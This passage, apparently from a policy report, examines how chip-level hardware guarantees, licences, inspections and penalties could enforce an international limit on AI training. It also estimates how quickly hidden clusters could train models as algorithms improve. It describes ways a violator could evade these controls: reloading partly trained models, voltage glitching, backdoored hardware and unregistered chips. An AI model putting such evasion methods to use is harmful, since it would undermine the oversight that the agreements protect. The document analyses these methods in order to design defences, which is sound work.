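A limit built into AI chips could stop a forbidden training run without anyone having to decide whether the breach justified a war. If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, the chips stop there whether the developer wanted to exceed it by 1 per cent or tenfold. Other states don't have to detect the attempt, agree on what it means or take on the burden of responding. Supporters hope this would work even on parties that threats cannot deter, such as terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and states powerful enough to withstand it.

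The most developed design is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It would equip AI chips with security hardware that can prove how the owner has used them and, optionally, block uses that the parties have forbidden.

### How the hardware works

The main component is a guarantee processor, a small processor added between the AI chip and the outside world. It monitors the data and instructions going in and out, encrypts what leaves the chip, and signs statements about the chip's work. Other states could learn from these statements that training a model took less than 10^24 FLOP, without learning the exact figure or how the model works.

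Counting operations is harder when thousands of chips train one model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each guarantee processor keep a separate tally for every chip that has contributed to its data, and attach these tallies to any results it sends. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. Separate tallies give the correct total of 3,000, whereas a single running total would count the first chip's 2,000 operations twice and give 5,000.

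A developer could try to evade the count by taking a partly trained model off the chips and loading it again as new data. To prevent this, the processor could require an auditor to confirm where large amounts of incoming data came from, or require proof that the data had existed for some months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP in successive runs would take at least 30 months. The hardware could therefore slow a developer who tried to gain an advantage through many small runs.

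None of this helps if the owner can disconnect the guarantee processor, so a secure enclosure surrounds it and the AI chip. A conductive mesh in the enclosure detects cuts by changes in its electrical properties, and other sensors detect lasers, radiation or sudden changes in voltage and temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone unplugs the device. When they detect tampering, the device erases the secret keys it needs to sign statements that others will trust. It could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by applying excessive voltage to its circuits.

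An enclosure that reveals tampering may be enough for verification alone, because inspectors can check it later. Enforcement requires a device that disables the chip as soon as someone tampers with it, because a government that has decided to break an agreement openly does not mind leaving evidence.

The rule set is part of the guarantee processor's software. It might limit the computation used to train any model, require safety tests during training, or prevent powerful models from leaving protected chips. The processor accepts new rules only if they carry digital signatures from the parties entitled to approve them.

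An owner could still decline to install stricter rules, or block a remote command to shut down. The designers deal with this by making each chip's licence to operate expire, perhaps every three months. A chip without a new licence would stop working or switch to a restricted mode. A licence could also require the latest software. According to Petrie and colleagues, letting a licence expire is the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely.

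This kind of off-switch can be slow. In the earlier example, governments agreed on what the breach meant 18 weeks after it began, which left 8 weeks before breakout. If the violator had renewed its three-month licences just before the decision, its chips would run for another 13 weeks, and the shutdown would come five weeks after breakout. With four-week licences, it would come at least four weeks before breakout. Frequent renewals are more work for operators but let an authority shut chips down sooner, though only rules that the chips can check themselves take effect immediately.

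### Fixed rules and discretion

A fixed rule set applies equally to every user, and users can know in advance what it forbids. Licences let an authority single out one user because of something the chips cannot detect, such as refusing to admit inspectors.

Some limits are much easier than others to turn into fixed rules. Chips can count operations, but they cannot detect whether a user searching a computer system for security flaws intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. The training ceiling in the treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore be easier to automate than its restrictions on research. Petrie and Aarne hope that better software will eventually recognise particular training methods, but a new method might not resemble anything the software was designed to find.

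Location checks also give an authority discretion. A chip messages a trusted server and measures how long the reply takes. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the server is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If the chip cannot show that it is in a permitted area, it stops working. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

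Discretion over renewing licences is particularly useful when chips disappear. A government might report losing 5,000 chips that it had moved to a secret data centre. If the licensing authority could prove that it had stopped renewing their licences, other states could be more confident that nobody was using the chips.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise in which owners choose a rule themselves and lock their chips into it for a fixed period. Two rivals could take turns locking part of their stock, so neither would have to commit all its chips first. They could promise to renew each lock well before it expired, so a failure to renew would give the other side some warning.

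### What changes in the payoff calculation

Hardware enforcement makes a breach less likely to succeed, while the penalty can stay the same. Let s be the chance that the chips stop an attempted breach. The expected gain then falls from g to (1 − s)g, and the penalty deters when

pF > (1 − s)g.

In the earlier example with a prize worth 1,000, deterring a breach that added ten percentage points to the chance of winning required a penalty above 125. If the chips stop nine attempts in ten, a penalty above 12.5 is enough. For a one-point breach that the other parties would detect and punish one time in ten, the required penalty falls from 100 to 10. With such chips, weak sanctions could deter breaches that they could not deter alone.

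These figures assume that the government doesn't know whether its attempt will work, but it could experiment on its own chips first. At the H100 price given earlier, destroying 300 chips in failed experiments would cost less than $10 million. Once the government had a reliable method, s would be close to zero, and the penalty would again have to exceed 125. Hardware is therefore a much better deterrent if an attacker has to open every chip separately than if one software flaw unlocks them all.

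Hardware does not remove the need for punishment either, because states still have to make chip factories install the devices and make owners register their chips and admit inspectors. Aarne and Petrie write that the parties could do without a register only if the enclosures were perfectly secure, the rules blocked every violation, and nobody could use unprotected chips to break the agreement. They think these conditions are very unlikely to hold when states first rely on the system.

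### Checking for altered chips

A manufacturer or an intelligence agency might also alter chips before they leave the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, for example one in 1,000. Inspectors would check that the devices behave as expected, that tampering disables them, and that detailed images match the agreed design.

If an attacker alters n devices and inspectors select each device with probability r, the chance that they test at least one altered device is

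1 − (1 − r)^n.

Aarne and Petrie's footnote mistakenly describes this as the chance of testing none, but their result for a batch of 1,000 is correct:

| Altered devices | Chance of catching the batch, testing 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catching the batch, testing 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

At the lower testing rate of one device in 1,000, a batch of 50 altered devices would escape detection about 95 per cent of the time. If each device were as powerful as an H100, the batch could reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight months at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. A batch of 1,000 would take about 12 days. This testing rate is therefore much better at preventing a quick breach than a slow one. It offers almost no protection against the theft of a powerful model, because a single altered device may be enough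 for that.

Testing one device in 50 would catch most batches of 50, but would be much more expensive, especially as some tests destroy the device. The table's figures also hold only if a test always reveals the alteration. If only detailed imaging could reveal it, and inspectors imaged a tenth of the devices they sampled, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63 to about 10 per cent.

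An attacker could not avoid this risk by altering the devices gradually, because altering twenty batches of 50 is as likely to be caught as altering one batch of 1,000. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute devices to customers at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to collect the altered ones. A buyer receiving a tenth of production would get about five of the altered devices in a batch of 50.

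### Older and unregistered chips

A violator could avoid these controls by using chips that don't have them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security, and that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner.

Supporters reply that unprotected chips become less important as newer ones replace them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

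The estimate assumes that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing quickly. If an agreement halted chip production, the old chips would remain a large share of the stock until they wore out. The parties would have to find these chips and add protection to them, perhaps by replacing the network cards that connect machines within a data centre. Aarne and Petrie think a census could find nearly all of them fairly easily, because a small number of large companies own the vast majority.

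A country that can make its own chips could still leave the system by producing unprotected ones. This would take time, so other states would have a chance to react.

### Tampering and backdoors

Petrie and Aarne concede that governments can probably defeat the best enclosures available. AI chips are also difficult to enclose because some give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure must release while still keeping tools out. An attacker may not need to open the enclosure, because a precisely timed change in voltage during start-up can make some chips accept software without a valid signature.

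Supporters answer that the enclosure needs only to make tampering slow and hard to hide. If attackers had to open thousands of devices one by one, cameras and surprise inspections would have a good chance of catching them. These measures don't help against a software flaw that lets a state unlock a very large number of chips at once while its rivals' chips remain restricted. Aarne and Petrie's model suggested that this possibility makes enforced rules less stable, and they think it could also make such rules unacceptable to many important states.

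A state may also suspect that a rival has built a flaw into the hardware on purpose. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and China could suspect the same of American security hardware. They recommend publishing the design and having experts from rival states develop it together, so that the designers have to justify each choice to people looking for deliberate flaws.

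If rivals could not cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would run only when both gave the same result. Neither side could then secretly permit a forbidden run, but either could shut the chip down by making its processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors and following the majority. This would prevent such shutdowns if the parties could find a third manufacturer they both trusted.

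### Who controls the licences

An authority that can switch off a secret training project could also switch off a rival's AI industry, or use licences to punish a company for its politics. A system that only verifies what chips do gives governments much less of this power.

Aarne and Petrie's main safeguard for enforced rules is approver consensus, which requires a small group of major states to all sign any change. This would prevent any state from imposing a rule that favoured only itself, but the approver least worried about AI could block every stricter limit.

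Requiring consensus is also risky when software expires, because a state could halt everyone's chips by refusing to approve the next version, perhaps after secretly removing the restrictions from its own chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers extend the existing version. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers had to sign, any two could threaten to let the software expire unless the third met their demands. Hardware that records everything an approver signs might prevent secret extensions, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

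A baseline rule set would limit the damage from such disputes by letting chips without a valid licence run approved programs or work in clusters too small to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. The permissions would have to be permanent to offer real protection, so the parties could not reliably correct a mistake in them. For instance, if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous, some owners might refuse an update that restricted them.

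### How close the hardware is to use

Many proposed agreements already rely on such controls. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in 2026, four include off-switches and three include licences built into the chips' firmware, the low-level software that runs them. Only Scher and Thiergart's report includes both. They estimated that most verification methods needed years of research, but that one version of the guarantee hardware could probably be ready to add to existing chips in under two years.

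By April 2025, researchers had built a prototype that monitored a chip's power use. Nvidia had also released an early version of confidential computing for its AI chips. This feature protects data during processing and can provide evidence of what software is running. The early version worked only on single machines, and Nvidia did not claim it could resist sophisticated physical attacks. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security were developing ways to use such features to record how a model was trained. These tools could support verification, but they could not prevent an owner from running different software. Location checks may be easier to introduce than full enforcement, because a chip only has to prove its identity and exchange messages with a server.

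Enforcement through chips depends heavily on chip makers, because their designs are generally secret and many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that an outside project, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million, start with the network card, which other companies can make. Data centre owners would still have to install it. If the card worked easily with existing machines, deployment could take two to four years. If manufacturers instead had to redesign their chips and began at the end of 2026, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that unprotected chips would remain useful for frontier development until between 2030 and 2034.

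## How much a small breach could gain, and how quickly

Until protected chips replace ordinary ones, a government could break an agreement using unrestricted hardware. Its gain would depend on how many chips it has, how long it can run them and how good its algorithms are. Much of the disagreement over enforcement is about these quantities. If a small hidden cluster needs years to produce anything dangerous, the other parties can investigate slowly and punish mildly, but if it needs only weeks, they may have to respond to a breach that still looks minor.

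A rough calculation gives the scale. Assume that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and that training uses 40 per cent of this capacity. Each chip then contributes 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14).

| Chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
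| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues base their figure of two years for 16 chips on 50 per cent utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed of an H100. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

A real project would take longer than the table suggests, because developers run many experiments before the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024. If a secret project divided its computing the same way, a model with a final run of 10^24 FLOP would need 10^25 FLOP in total, and 10,000 chips would take a month instead of three days. A team that copied a published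 method could skip most of the experiments.

Judged on computing power alone, a small breach gains little. A training run just over the MIRI treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP gives the violator little direct advantage. A violator seeking a lead would more plausibly attempt a run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the size that Wasil and colleagues gave for the strongest systems of 2024. With today's algorithms, 1,000 hidden chips would take eight years to complete that run.

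### What better algorithms change

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If it triples each year, 16 chips that would need five years to match a 10^24 FLOP run with today's algorithms would need 20 months with next year's and under 7 months with those of the year after. For 10,000 chips, the time falls from three days to 23 hours and then to 8 hours. This speedup hardly matters for enforcement, since few governments could respond even within three days. It matters much more for a 10^26 FLOP run, which would take the same 10,000 chips 14 weeks with next year's algorithms instead of 41.

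A violator with only 16 chips would finish training sooner if it waited for better algorithms before starting. If it waited a year and a half and then trained for 11 months, it would finish in about two and a half years, half the time it would need if it started at once. Waiting helps only if somebody keeps improving the algorithms, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. They point out that if efficiency triples every year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored must shrink to a third of its size each year. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, and to less than a single chip after three.

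The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from very large datasets. More recent estimates are higher and vary widely.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They estimated how much of the improvement came from additional computing power and credited the rest to better algorithms. To isolate the effect of computing power, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in the same generation share algorithms and data. On average, the results imply that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a range of 1 to 50. The first two generations imply a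 four- or fivefold gain and the third a twentyfold gain, and Ho and colleagues do not know why the third differs so much.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Its simpler method is to choose a capability score, find the models that set new records for reaching it with the least computation, and measure how quickly the record falls. The median across scores is 16, and a weighted average gives about 60. The author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

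A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that its detailed results included yearly gains as low as 1.2 and as high as 19,000, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. The author removed both models and still got 16 and 44, and the commenter withdrew that part of the objection. Other doubts remain, because developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. Even so, the commenter and the author both thought it plausible that the computation needed for one high score would fall about thirteenfold within a year.

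Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from a research group that tracks AI development, reviews these and other studies and settles on a best guess of about 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The differences have large effects on what a hidden cluster could do:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 16 chips match a 10^24 run: after 1 year | After 2 years | 10,000 chips match a 10^26 run: after 1 year | After 2 years |
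|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 20 months | 7 months | 14 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 6 times | 10 months | 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 days |
| 10 times | 6 months | 18 days | 4 weeks | 3 days |
| 16 times | 4 months | 7 days | 18 days | 27 hours |
| 60 times | 30 days | 12 hours | 5 days | 2 hours |

In the earlier example, the other parties had 26 weeks to stop a breach. With today's algorithms, the run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips would take longer than that. After a year of progress at any of the rates in the table, it would take much less, and at the highest rates inspectors would have almost no time to investigate.

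### Which rate applies to a secret project

The highest estimates measure catch-up, which is how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing capability with less computation. Catching up is easier than going first because a developer already knows that the goal is achievable and can use a stronger model to generate training data for a weaker one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, using 3 per cent of the computation. A violator cannot use this method to surpass the strongest model it can learn from.

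The right rate to use therefore depends on what the parties fear. If they fear existing models in the wrong hands, the catch-up rate matters, because it determines how soon a small group could build its own. If they fear systems more capable than any today, the rate at the frontier matters, and it is probably slower. MIRI's author warns that the frontier rate is harder to measure, because it depends on how well older algorithms would have performed with far more computing power than anyone gave them.

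Small clusters may also benefit less from new algorithms than large ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 6 in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and by a factor of 26 in a run thirty times larger. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI. A team with 100 hidden chips might find a promising method but have no way to tell whether it would work in a large run.

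The evidence for this comes from very small experiments, whose results the researchers extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to the scale of real models. Epoch AI also thinks much of the recent gain came from better training data, and the limit may not apply to better data in the same way.

A secret project would probably improve its algorithms more slowly than the wider industry has, though nobody has measured how much more slowly. The rates above describe a period in which the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold each year and the world's stock of AI chips more than threefold, according to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. A government hiding a project cannot recruit or buy chips at that pace without attracting attention.

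### The enforcement breaking point

As the computation needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors have to find smaller and smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point" and measure it in computation or an equivalent, such as cluster size. They look for this point in three tasks: preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding existing hidden chips.

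They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, because smaller facilities are harder to detect and there are more similar buildings to rule out. Monitoring known chips becomes more expensive, since there are more sites to watch, but inspectors can still check each chip and cut its power if necessary. New chips come from a handful of factories, which inspectors can watch whatever the threshold is. A secret chip factory might become feasible if much simpler chips were enough for a breach, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

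Smaller sites are harder to identify from above because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which few buildings of that size have. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive cooling.

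Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, the power that 100 H100-equivalents need. Millions of ordinary businesses in the United States use as much. A government could also generate the power on site, which would keep it out of the grid's records.

The claim that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 MW rests on a single study, by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its test, but the test included only four smaller ones, and it missed them all. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this shows what one researcher could do with public data and does not establish a lower limit. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents,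 are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100.

Given these limits, satellites alone cannot enforce the low training ceiling in the MIRI treaty, even if algorithms do not improve. A site with slightly under 10,000 H100-equivalents, just too small for satellites to recognise reliably, could pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days and perform more than 10^26 FLOP in a year. At the price given earlier, its chips would cost about $310 million, which many governments could afford.

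Records of chip sales can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15 per cent. It looked only for large facilities, so a full search would find more. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unexplained after further work. One per cent of those would fill a cluster of 10,000. If a government is hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a site of 100,000, although it would be hard to conceal.

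An agreement would be especially vulnerable at the start. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days to declare their chips and move them into monitored facilities. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 chips could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, forty times the ceiling. They suggest that the largest data centres could report within ten days and medium-sized ones within the next thirty, but note that staging the process might give states more opportunity to hide chips.

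AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors working alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. That is plausible for declared sites, but a hidden site has no inspectors and is more likely to be discovered through its staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI research, so other states might notice if some of them disappeared from public work. A small site would need fewer of these people, so there would be fewer disappearances to notice.

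### Whether a small lead lasts

A violator that escapes detection still has to turn its head start into an advantage its rivals cannot undo. In ordinary competition, leads have been short. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of one another on their scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the gap amounted to four or five months of progress. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

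Under a halt, the violator's lead can grow. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone, with no increase in computing power, would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). Two years of secret work at that pace would improve capability by about as much as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Few people would call that considerable lead dominance, and a project with a small staff would probably achieve less.

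The rivals would also have far more chips once they discovered the breach and resumed work. Suppose the violator has 10,000 hidden chips and algorithms ten times as efficient as everyone else's, while a rival has a million chips in declared facilities. The rival can still train models with ten times as much effective computing power as the violator. To match it, the violator would need algorithms a hundred times as efficient as everyone else's. By Epoch AI's best guess, the whole industry takes two years to make that much progress.

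This reassurance would fail if AI systems began to speed up their own improvement. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI carries out AI research, the feedback might produce superintelligence within months or a couple of years. They cite forecasts that this research will be automated between 2028 and 2033. A small lead at the right moment could then grow very large before rivals had time to use their extra chips.

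Cunningham and colleagues set out what this would require. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without more staff or computing power. A secret project is in roughly that position, because it cannot easily add either. Acceleration depends on three elasticities, each of which measures the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

- a is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the pace of further improvement. It is usually well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find.
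- b is the effect of AI capability on the pace of improvement.
- c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

Progress accelerates by itself if

a + bc > 1.

If the sum is 0.7, for example, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises new progress by only 0.7 per cent, so the growth rate gradually falls. If the sum is 1.1, each gain makes the next one come faster.

Using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration would be self-sustaining if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of around 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. A ten-point rise would quadruple research productivity at 15 per cent per point and multiply it by about 2.4 at 9 per cent. By this estimate, AI is speeding up research considerably, but not yet enough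 for a project with fixed resources to accelerate by itself.

The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has been growing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A temporary spurt could also come earlier. If AI improves only one of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, overall efficiency can at most double, however good that process becomes. Such a spurt would end without producing an explosion, but it might still be large enough to matter to a rival.

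Epoch AI's article argues that an explosion is less likely than not, because much past progress seems to have depended on larger training runs. But it gives about a 15 per cent chance that algorithms and data would improve a hundred-thousandfold within a year once AI research is automated. That is a high probability for an agreement meant to prevent catastrophe.

Faster AI research would not necessarily bring military or economic power at the same speed. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. This supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about whether a lead in AI would bring dominance. It is much less reassuring to those who mainly fear loss of control, since a violator doesn't need to stay ahead for long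 to cause that disaster.

AI companies could narrow the uncertainty with information they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI models as researchers.

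A more direct test would hold a research team's staff and chips constant for several months and measure how quickly its models improved with the help of AI. Epoch AI suggests a similar study of how a shortage of computing power affects progress. The team's rate of progress would show roughly what a hidden project could achieve. If progress slowed, the parties could probably tolerate some delay in finding small clusters. If it sped up, they would have to treat any cluster large enough to sustain the research as a possible breakout.

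## Whether small breaches can be told from errors and false alarms

If the parties treated every suspicious cluster as a possible breakout, they would catch more violators but also punish more states that had done nothing wrong. A power meter can fail, a customs clerk can record a shipment of chips twice, and an ordinary factory can use as much electricity as a small data centre. The smaller the apparent breaches the parties respond to, the more often the cause will be an innocent one like these.

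The condition used so far, pF > g, leaves out false alarms. As in the deposit example, let f be the chance of a false alarm and B the value of the agreement to a party, now counted per period. A state can expect B − fF if it complies and B + g − pF if it breaks the agreement. Compliance is at least as good when

F ≥ g / (p − f).

Only the extra risk that comes with a breach deters, because the state may be punished either way. As with the deposit, a complying party will also stay only if

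fF ≤ B.

Suppose a breach gains 10, and the parties can choose between a cautious trigger and a sensitive one:

| Trigger | Chance of punishing a breach (p) | Chance of a false alarm (f) | Penalty needed (F) | Expected loss to a complying party each period (fF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.9 |
| Sensitive | 0.8 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |

When false alarms are counted, the sensitive trigger needs a larger penalty than the cautious one, and honest parties lose more than six times as much under it. A state that values the agreement at 3 a period would leave under the sensitive trigger but not under the cautious one. Under the older condition, which ignores false alarms, the sensitive trigger would look better because it needs a penalty of only 12.5, against 16.7 for the cautious one.

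Some penalty can satisfy both conditions only if

p/f ≥ 1 + g/B.

With the cautious trigger, p is 12 times f, so an agreement can survive a temptation up to 11 times its value to its members. With the sensitive trigger, the limit is 1.7 times. Beyond these limits, raising the penalty F doesn't help, because any penalty large enough to deter violators also drives out the parties that comply. If breaking an AI agreement is very tempting, its members therefore need very reliable evidence as well as severe penalties.

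Economists already count mistakes among the complications of law enforcement, as in Polinsky and Shavell's survey *law, public enforcement of* (2008). Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe the standard result that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. In the example, either lowering p from 0.6 to 0.5 or raising f from 0.05 to 0.15 increases the required penalty to about 22. But a complying party expects to lose 1.1 a period with the lower p and 3.3 with the higher f. This difference matters more in a treaty than in criminal law because a state can leave a treaty.

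Most alarms would probably be false even with the cautious trigger. If a state breaks the agreement in one period out of twenty, 39 per cent of alarms from the cautious trigger and 12 per cent from the sensitive one point to a real breach. Better deterrence lowers both percentages because there are fewer real breaches to detect.

Supporters of a low trigger can reply that missing a breach could be far worse than punishing an innocent state. Suppose a response does 20 units of harm to an innocent state, while an unanswered breach does 1,000. Responding is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above about 2 per cent, so even a sensitive alarm that is usually false can justify a response. The presumption about intent in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted rests on similar reasoning. But if the parties acted every time the chance was just above 2 per cent, about 49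 of every 50 states they punished would be innocent, and few would stay in the agreement. The calculation also leaves out the option of investigating first.

### Why innocent parties may have to suffer

Game theorists have studied how cooperation can last when nobody sees exactly what the others do. The best-known model comes from *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), in which the members of a cartel agree to limit production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean that a firm has cheated or only that demand was weak. The firms cooperate until the price falls below a trigger level, then compete freely for a fixed number of periods before returning to the agreement.

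The threat of a price war deters every firm in the model from cheating, so each price war is a response to bad luck. The firms can work this out, but they have to fight the price war anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

For an AI agreement, this means that trust alone is not a good reason to ignore an alarm. It also shows the advantage of temporary punishment. If one false alarm ended an agreement for good, the agreement would last 20 periods on average with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per period, and just over three with a rate of 30 per cent.

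Later work on the model favours strong penalties over sensitive triggers. Pearce (1992), quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that a wider trigger with a milder punishment generally wastes some of the benefits of cooperation, because it is worse at separating good behaviour from bad. In the best arrangement, players either keep cooperating or switch to the worst outcome they can sustain. However, players in the model have no chance to investigate. A failed AI agreement might also, at worst, lead to a race that nobody could stop again, whereas the worst outcome of a failed cartel is a period of low profits.

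George Downs and David Rocke make a different case for tolerance in their 1995 book *Optimal Imperfection?*, which deals largely with trade. Governments cannot predict how much pressure domestic interest groups will put on them. They would therefore be reluctant to sign an agreement with penalties high enough to prevent every tariff violation, or would sign only a shallow one. So Downs and Rocke think a moderate penalty can be best, one that governments usually want to avoid but will sometimes accept.

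Suppose a breach usually gains 10, but in one period out of ten domestic pressure raises the gain to 50. With the cautious trigger, deterring every breach requires a penalty of 91, and a complying party loses 4.5 a period to false alarms. Deterring only the ordinary breaches requires a penalty of 18, and the loss falls to 0.9. A party is then better off with the milder penalty as long as each exceptional breach by its partner causes it less than about 36 in harm. A temporary tariff might well do less harm than that, and so might a laboratory that exceeds a training limit once under commercial pressure, but a government's bid for a decisive advantage would do more.

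### What happens in the laboratory

Researchers have tested punishment under uncertainty with public goods games. Each member of a small group receives some money and can keep it or pay it into a shared fund. Each payment benefits the group by more than the amount paid, but a member earns more by keeping the money and still sharing in the fund. In some versions, members can then pay to punish one another by reducing their earnings. When everyone sees exactly what the others contributed, allowing punishment usually raises contributions.

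Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, added false alarms. They put 339 students at the University of New South Wales into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student contributed either all 20 tokens or none. In half the conditions, one contribution in ten appeared in the public record as a failure to contribute, while real failures always appeared correctly. Each point spent on standard punishment took 3 points from its target, and each point spent on strong punishment took 6.

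| Average per round | No punishment | Standard punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, accurate records | 5.6 | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| Contribution, one in ten recorded wrongly | 4.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Earnings, accurate records | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Earnings, one in ten recorded wrongly | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

In Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, stronger punishment raised earnings when records were accurate. When there were false alarms, standard punishment left groups worse off than no punishment, because students kept paying to punish one another without reaching full cooperation. Strong punishment made nearly everyone contribute, but its cost used up most of the gain. Ambrus and Greiner call the loss from standard punishment significant, but their direct comparison of groups with and without it is not statistically significant (p = 0.319). The difference between standard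 and strong punishment is statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives some support to the view that severe penalties are better than moderate ones, but less to the idea that any penalty is better than none.

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had 192 subjects in Bonn play in groups of four for ten periods. The subjects saw signals of one another's contributions that were accurate 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time. They punished in 13 per cent of possible cases when the signals were always accurate and in 25 per cent when half were wrong, although each punishment was a little milder. The researchers had expected people to punish less when they were less sure.

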